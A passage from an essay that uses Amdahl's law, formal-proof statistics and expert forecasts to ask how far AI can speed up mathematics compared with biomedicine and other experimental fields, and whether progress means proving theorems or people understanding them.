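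The published figures don't show how close Axiom's agents were to this situation. If there were 50 agents and a line of Lean has about 15 tokens, each one produced about six tokens of the final code per second. Large models can write several times that fast. The agents spent the rest of the time reasoning, writing drafts that they threw away and waiting for Lean, in unknown proportions.

Longer formal code also means more work for everyone who later builds on it. Axiom has since formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry. This took some 16 million lines, or more than 2,000 per page (Axiom, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, 2026). Other researchers are meant to import this code into their own proofs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a badly executed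 effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. If AI models can shorten such a library as much as they shortened the Riemann proof, a few extra days of AI reasoning could save many users a lot of compiling time.

### Arithmetic inside Lean

The Riemann proof is long but contains little heavy arithmetic. One of Sutherland's checkers, lean4lean, stops when a step takes too long. At its default limit, it stopped on calculations in only five of the 175,187 files, and it accepted all five files once he raised the limit.

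Lean's kernel does whole-number arithmetic quickly, but it carries out most other calculations by applying definitions one at a time, which is far slower than running an ordinary program. Users can instead compile a calculation into machine code and accept the result, but they must then assume that the compiler is correct. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't use this shortcut.

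Mathematicians often run a large calculation outside Lean, as they did with the SAT solving for the empty hexagon and the interval arithmetic for the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, so the checking times for the Lean code don't include the heaviest calculation.

A proof assistant can still handle a fairly large calculation itself, such as the 13-hour busy beaver check or Flyspeck's 5,000 processor-hours of inequalities. The few minutes that con-leche took are therefore typical of a long argument with short calculations, and a proof with millions of interval bounds could take far longer. Running the same bounds in Lean and in an ordinary program would show how much longer.

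### Measuring the acceleration

Amdahl's law also gives an upper limit on calculation's share of a project when the speed-up is known. If a project becomes S times faster and calculation keeps its old speed, calculation took at most 1/S of the original time. The 166-fold speed-up for Fermat's Last Theorem implies a share of at most 0.6%. If one of the October problems would have taken a person 1,000 hours (an assumption) and the model solved it in three, calculation would have taken at most 0.3% of the person's time.

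Anthropic may have compiled its Lean code on far more machines than Buzzard's team would have used. In that case calculation also sped up, and its original share could have been larger than these limits allow. The limits also apply only to problems that AI solved quickly. A release that averaged three hours per result would not have included any problem that requires a month of calculation.

Estimates for mathematics as a whole usually start from a count of solved problems, which varies with what people count. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. In its October release alone, OpenAI claims results on 372. Both figures can be right if only one includes special cases and minor questions. Counting papers instead of problems would nearly double OpenAI's total, to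 722.

A fixed list of problems avoids some of this. According to Leech and colleagues, the October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 most important open problems in a ranking made by AI models. The speed-up this represents depends on how many problems on the list mathematicians used to solve in a year. To take two invented rates, the release would represent 18 years of progress at five problems a year, but four and a half years at 20. The ranking could also favour problems with short, precise statements, which are easy to give to a model.

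Problems that people had long failed to solve give an even less reliable ratio. Mathematicians made no progress on the main questions behind OpenAI's ten results in the decade before August 2026, so the ratio of the new rate to the old one is infinite. The ten results also may not be typical, since OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar problems its model failed to solve.

As djbinder notes, a theorem stays proved. AI systems will therefore tend to use up the accessible problems on any fixed list, and they may solve the rest more slowly even as they improve. The remaining problems may also need more calculation than the ones they solved first.

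The number of papers can keep rising in the meantime. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) sees the start of a "massive explosion of mathematical outputs" in 2026. He also imagines, but doesn't predict, a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become superhuman at mathematics. To isolate the effect of calculation, researchers would need the time from posing each problem to checking its proof, including failed attempts, and a log of when the model was reasoning and when it was waiting for a program. OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its October results.

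## Expert judgement: mathematics beside the experimental sciences

Nobody has kept such logs for a whole field, so comparisons between fields rest on expert guesses. In November 2025, Duraisamy estimated that AI could speed up pure mathematics at most tenfold and commercial aviation at most 1.4-fold. He sorts the obstacles to progress into five kinds: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and a group that includes verification, regulation and peer review. He expects AI to help mainly with the first two, and with parts of experiments and verification. His limits assume that the work AI can help with makes up 90% of the total in mathematics and 30% in aviation.

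The guess for mathematics is much less reliable than the one for aviation. If the true share in aviation is 25% or 35%, the limit changes only to 1.33 or 1.54, but in mathematics a share of 85% gives a limit of 6.7, 95% gives 20 and 99% gives 100. Hardly anyone could tell 90% from 95% by reflecting on their own work, so the tenfold limit could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Duraisamy himself calls the analysis simplistic, because the five obstacles depend on one another and their proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold.

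Later evidence supports both higher and lower figures. The 166-fold speed-up in formalising Fermat's Last Theorem implies that AI could do at least 99.4% of that work. But the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates a personal gain of only about 50%, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours. By Amdahl's law, this implies that AI has taken over about a third of the work, which is close to Duraisamy's figure for aviation.

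The two figures differ because they describe different jobs. Translating a known theorem into Lean has a fixed goal, and agents could do nearly all of it. dynomight's job also includes thinking of theorems, reorganising the write-up and understanding the result. Daniel Litt was more sceptical still. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he doubted that the tools of the time raised productivity by more than a percent or two, since they made it easier to find a lemma in a paper but not to have a good idea.

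### A forecast for biomedical research

A more detailed estimate exists for biomedicine. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided a research project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publishing the results. Running the experiments is physical work, and the other eight tasks are mainly cognitive. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 or large (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). They chose a factor of 2 for current AI. For a future AI that works almost without supervision, they chose 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive ones.

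The factors of 25 and 100 are assumptions, not measured limits. Many of the large speed-ups behind them come from single tasks under favourable conditions. One compares the 8 minutes a program took to write an encyclopedia-style article with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. Some of the laboratory figures are companies' own claims.

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth, that nothing can shorten. The table shows how many months the project would take.

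| | Physical work at its old speed | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at its old speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the fastest case, the project goes ten times faster, and the share of total time spent on the three months of waiting rises from 8% to 83%. Without the waiting, the same factors would make the project 50 times faster.

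Making the thinking alone 100 times faster would speed up this biomedical project by a factor of 2.9, and would have sped up the empty hexagon proof by a factor of 77. The factors differ because physical work takes up a third of the biomedical project, whereas calculation took 0.3% of the mathematical one.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how well the largest factors would fit projects they had led. Those projects had lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive work took 73% of the time. Nearly all thought the factors too high for designing experiments (seven of seven answers), running them (seven of eight) and generating hypotheses (seven of eight). Two of these three tasks are cognitive, so the researchers doubted AI's thinking as well as its ability to speed up laboratory work. All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to assimilate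 new tools to limit progress, and six called this limit major or crucial. Eight people can't represent a whole field, though, and they answered before the AI results of 2026.

Mathematics shares some of the institutional delays that Hebenstreit and colleagues list. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round. An AI system that did the reviewer's reading instantly would save those six hours, but the rest of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals changed how they work.

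### Why formal subjects may speed up first

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) expect a similar contrast between fields. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, they argue that as ideas become almost effortless to produce, the means of testing them become the scarce resource. Formal and theoretical subjects may therefore speed up first. Lean has made it much easier to verify a theorem, whereas testing a promising drug molecule can take a decade.

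Tomašev and colleagues add that theory also takes resources, since OpenAI needed a large number of its most advanced agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. But those agents probably spent most of their time reasoning, so the resources they used reflect the demands of reasoning more than those of calculation.

Better thinkers might also need fewer experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, starts from the logic of Amdahl's law, with the example that a faster ride to the shop doesn't shorten the time spent choosing groceries.

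The argument continues with ways to shorten the part that seems fixed. A good enough reasoner might realise that existing data contain the answer, or find a quicker test. It could run many rough tests at once, or combine several questions in one experiment, even if the results are hard to untangle. It could even skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

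The historical examples support this only in part. Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in 1915, and it was first tested on new data at the solar eclipse of 1919. But the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so physicists who trusted it had little reason to wait. The Human Genome Project is a weaker example. Better methods and equipment let it map most of the genome in its final two years, but it still took 13 years instead of the planned 15, which is only about 15% faster. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that even extremely intelligent systems would sometimes have to wait for results.

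Mathematicians can use all of these shortcuts, and the first works better for them than for anyone else. The axioms settle every question that has a proof, so in principle a mathematician never needs new data from the world, though deriving the answer may take a long calculation.

### A calculation compared with an experiment

| | Experiment | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | needs equivalent apparatus, samples or patients | needs the program and a computer |
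| Running in parallel | possible until patients, materials or laboratories run out | possible until only serial steps remain |
| Cost | falls for some methods and rises for others | falls as chips and programs improve |
| Minimum duration | as long as the natural process takes | serial depth multiplied by the time for one step |
| Replacement by argument | usually partial | complete, if someone finds a proof |
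| Foreseeing the outcome | often impossible | often impossible without running it |

A calculation is much easier to repeat than an experiment. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that anyone can check a proof without the author's permission, whereas checking an experiment depends on whoever has the apparatus, samples or patients. He adds that machine checking can keep up with a growing number of AI-generated proofs, but that replicating experiments does not scale in this way. Dozens of people had compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the day after its release, whereas repeating a clinical trial that many times would take dozens of times as many patients.

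The supply of patients also limits how many trials can run at once. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI could make this worse, because more personalised treatments divide patients into smaller groups, which slows recruitment. Other experiments run in parallel quite easily. One automated chemistry laboratory described in Hebenstreit and colleagues' review handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days.

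Experiments don't always become cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, but that the cost of developing a drug, after inflation, roughly doubles every nine years. The cost of computing has fallen so steadily that some number theorists use the trend to predict when computers will be able to solve a problem. Litt told Epoch AI that such predictions are reasonably accurate, and gave the example of writing whole numbers as sums of three cubes. Mathematicians know roughly how hard each case is, so they can expect a computer twice as powerful to solve a few more.

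Experiments often have a minimum duration that more money can't reduce. One of the biomedical researchers had studied the effect of a treatment after three months, which takes three months to observe. Testing a drought-resistant crop takes at least one growing season. By contrast, enough machines could finish most of the calculations behind recent computer-assisted proofs within hours.

A long serial calculation is more like a slow clinical trial. Suppose testing the record Mersenne prime takes a day on one GPU. A candidate with ten times as many digits needs ten times as many squarings, and each squaring takes a little over ten times as long. The test would run for more than three months, and extra GPUs would barely shorten it. A mathematician who needed the result would have to wait, just as medical researchers wait for patients to respond. But a faster chip or a quicker way to multiply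 large numbers would shorten every step, whereas faster equipment doesn't make a treatment work sooner.

An argument can make a calculation unnecessary, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did for much of the work behind the Goldbach proof, but it can seldom replace the final experiment in an experimental science. Tomašev and colleagues explain that records of past patients reveal correlations but can't by themselves establish causes, and that simulations are often crude approximations of the real system. Calculations in pure mathematics don't have this problem, because the computer works with the numbers the theorem is about rather than a model of them. The main risk is a mistake in translating the mathematics into a program.

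The result of a calculation can be as hard to predict as the result of an experiment. The program and input determine a calculation's result, but there may be no quicker way to learn it than to carry out every step, as Wolfram argues for many processes. If a mathematician needs each result to choose the next calculation, a series of short calculations can delay her in the same way that a series of experiments delays a chemist.

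A mathematician can sometimes avoid waiting for an open question to be settled by proving her result for every possible answer. By 1934, number theorists had proved a conjecture of Gauss's about class numbers by showing that it holds whether the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The hypothesis itself was still open 90 years later.

### Reading and absorbing proofs

Mathematicians can often divide a calculation among machines or avoid it, so other parts of their work may delay them more. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the field's textbooks in the most natural form. AI has already sped up finding and verifying proofs in many cases. Tao calls acceptance "slow and human", and considers the final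 stage the slowest and the hardest for AI to improve. Unless mathematicians change their practices, he expects correct proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can explain, referee or use them.

Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* gives some idea of how long it takes to understand a proof. A specialist can often explain an important proof to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes, or to a room of them in an hour. Reading the same proof in a 15- or 20-page paper takes them hours or perhaps days. Communication between subfields is much worse, and most people at an average talk for a general mathematical audience get little from it.

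A single reader who took one working day per paper would need about three years to read the 722 papers that OpenAI published in October. If 722 people read one each, they would finish in a day, but each would understand only one paper. Adding readers therefore covers more theorems without making any one person learn faster.

A proof that a computer checks in minutes can take a person far longer to read. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that Alpöge's announcement of the Riemann proof was four pages long. Reading the proof's 17 million lines of Lean at one line a second, without breaks or time to think, would take almost 200 days. Even the shortened version would take 21 hours.

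AI doesn't always make a proof easier to learn from. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ideas. He also worries about proofs that read too smoothly, because polishing can remove signs that readers should slow down, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma in a human paper. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

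Better explanations could still save readers a lot of time. Evan Chen, a specialist in olympiad mathematics, told Epoch AI that AI could make it much easier to enter a new field, which currently takes years of background study. Collas agrees that AI can help individuals catch up, but doesn't think it can speed up the discussion through which a field reaches consensus. In *LLMs in math 2026*, the mathematician Pixton (2026) writes that AI agents now program his example calculations in a fraction of the time. But he thinks AI has only this year begun to help his understanding more than it hurts it, and that the effect is still small.

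A burst of results can also discourage people from studying a subject. Early in his career, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began to avoid the field. He did not think it was exhausted. Collas retells this story to show that results can appear faster than people understand them, even without AI.

Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes doing something similar on a smaller scale. He announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk but never wrote out the proof. He now believes that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write up the proof.

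### Choosing problems and starting new fields

Many mathematicians already accept that AI will do most of the proving. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Mathematicians or AI systems will still have to decide what to prove.

The supply of good problems could run short. The economics writer Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, distinguishes a single large jump from growth that continues year after year. He thinks AI could soon solve almost every problem that mathematicians now find interesting. Progress would then slow to the human rate, because the remaining work would be finding new problems and fields, which he considers the hardest part of mathematics. More computers for calculation would not help with finding them.

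AI systems and their users already seem to work on the same problems. Litt reports that three groups proved Feige's 1/e conjecture at almost the same time and in very similar ways, and that two of them said AI had found the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reproduced each other's results. Litt estimates that such duplicate work adds little value to mathematics beyond the cost of the tokens. If this continues, doubling the number of AI mathematicians will produce fewer than twice as many new theorems, even with unlimited machine time for calculation.

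A new field needs new concepts as well as new problems. Collas considers choosing definitions the scarce part of mathematics, and wrote in August 2026 that no AI system yet did this. Nineteenth-century algebra shows why concepts matter. Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and Galois then developed a theory that explains which equations have such formulas. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

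Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect people to keep formulating and ranking questions even if their help with research no longer makes much difference. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking only what will happen to mathematics, because that treats mathematicians as spectators. He wants them to decide what they will make happen.

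### Theorems proved or theorems understood

Other mathematicians expect AI to take over all of these tasks. In their interviews with Epoch AI, Richard Borcherds predicted that AI would eventually become so good that human intervention would only make its work worse, and Timothy Gowers expected it to do everything a human mathematician does. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, thinks AI will soon be at least as creative as the most creative mathematicians alive. Litt imagines a future in which models also build theories and make conjectures from about 2029.

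The events of 2026 make it risky to assume that any of this work will continue to need people. In his interview early that year, Litt said that the open problems AI could solve were comparable to middling or easier olympiad problems. By the end of November, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The choice of problems may therefore limit progress only temporarily.

Human understanding is a different kind of limit, because an AI system can choose a problem for people but can't understand the answer for them. Whether this slows mathematics depends on whether progress means proving theorems or people understanding them.

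An example with invented figures shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a result takes 100 weeks from the first question until other mathematicians understand it. Choosing the problem takes 5 weeks, finding and writing the proof 84, calculation 1, and absorbing the result 10. AI then does the proving 100 times faster and, in the second row of the table, the choosing as well. The figures in brackets are calculation's share of the remaining time.

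| | Speed-up in proving theorems | Speed-up in understanding them |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the problems | 13 times (15%) | 5.9 times (6%) |
| AI chooses the problems | 48 times (53%) | 8.4 times (8%) |

Eliminating calculation would raise the speed-up only from 5.9 to 6.3 if people choose the problems and have to understand the results, but from 48 to 101 if AI chooses the problems and a checked proof is enough. In this example, calculation is the main limit only when AI does everything else and nobody waits for people to understand the result.

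An AI mathematician can start on the next proof while people are still absorbing the last one. But the number of theorems that people understand can grow only as fast as they learn. If mathematicians used to spend a tenth of their working time reading and now spend all of it, they can absorb ten times as many theorems. Going beyond that would take clearer explanations or more mathematicians.

Thurston thought understanding was the right measure. He compared collecting answers to printing the first 10,000 primes and then realising one didn't want the printout. He believed the computer proof of the four-colour theorem caused controversy because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they doubted it.

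The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, PYTHIAGORA, that could answer any properly stated mathematical question. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, uses this example to explain that a bare answer lacks the methods, constructions and connections to other problems that proofs contain and that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, disagreed with him in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*. They argued that understanding has many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from his own needs. They also thought that his criticism might apply better to other sciences, which have much weaker ways of establishing that a result is reliable. The reliability of mathematical results is a reason to count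 proved theorems, because people can safely use a theorem without following its proof.

Davies thinks solving problems people can't understand wastes compute, unless the result has a use they can verify in the real world. One of his readers, Doug Clow, replied that AI systems could look for the uses as well. Another, Jeremy Fox, pointed out that chess players have accepted results they can't understand since the 1970s, when computers began to solve certain endgames. Some positions that experts had considered drawn turned out to be wins that could take several hundred moves. Nobody doubts that those moves are best, although even the top grandmasters don't understand why.
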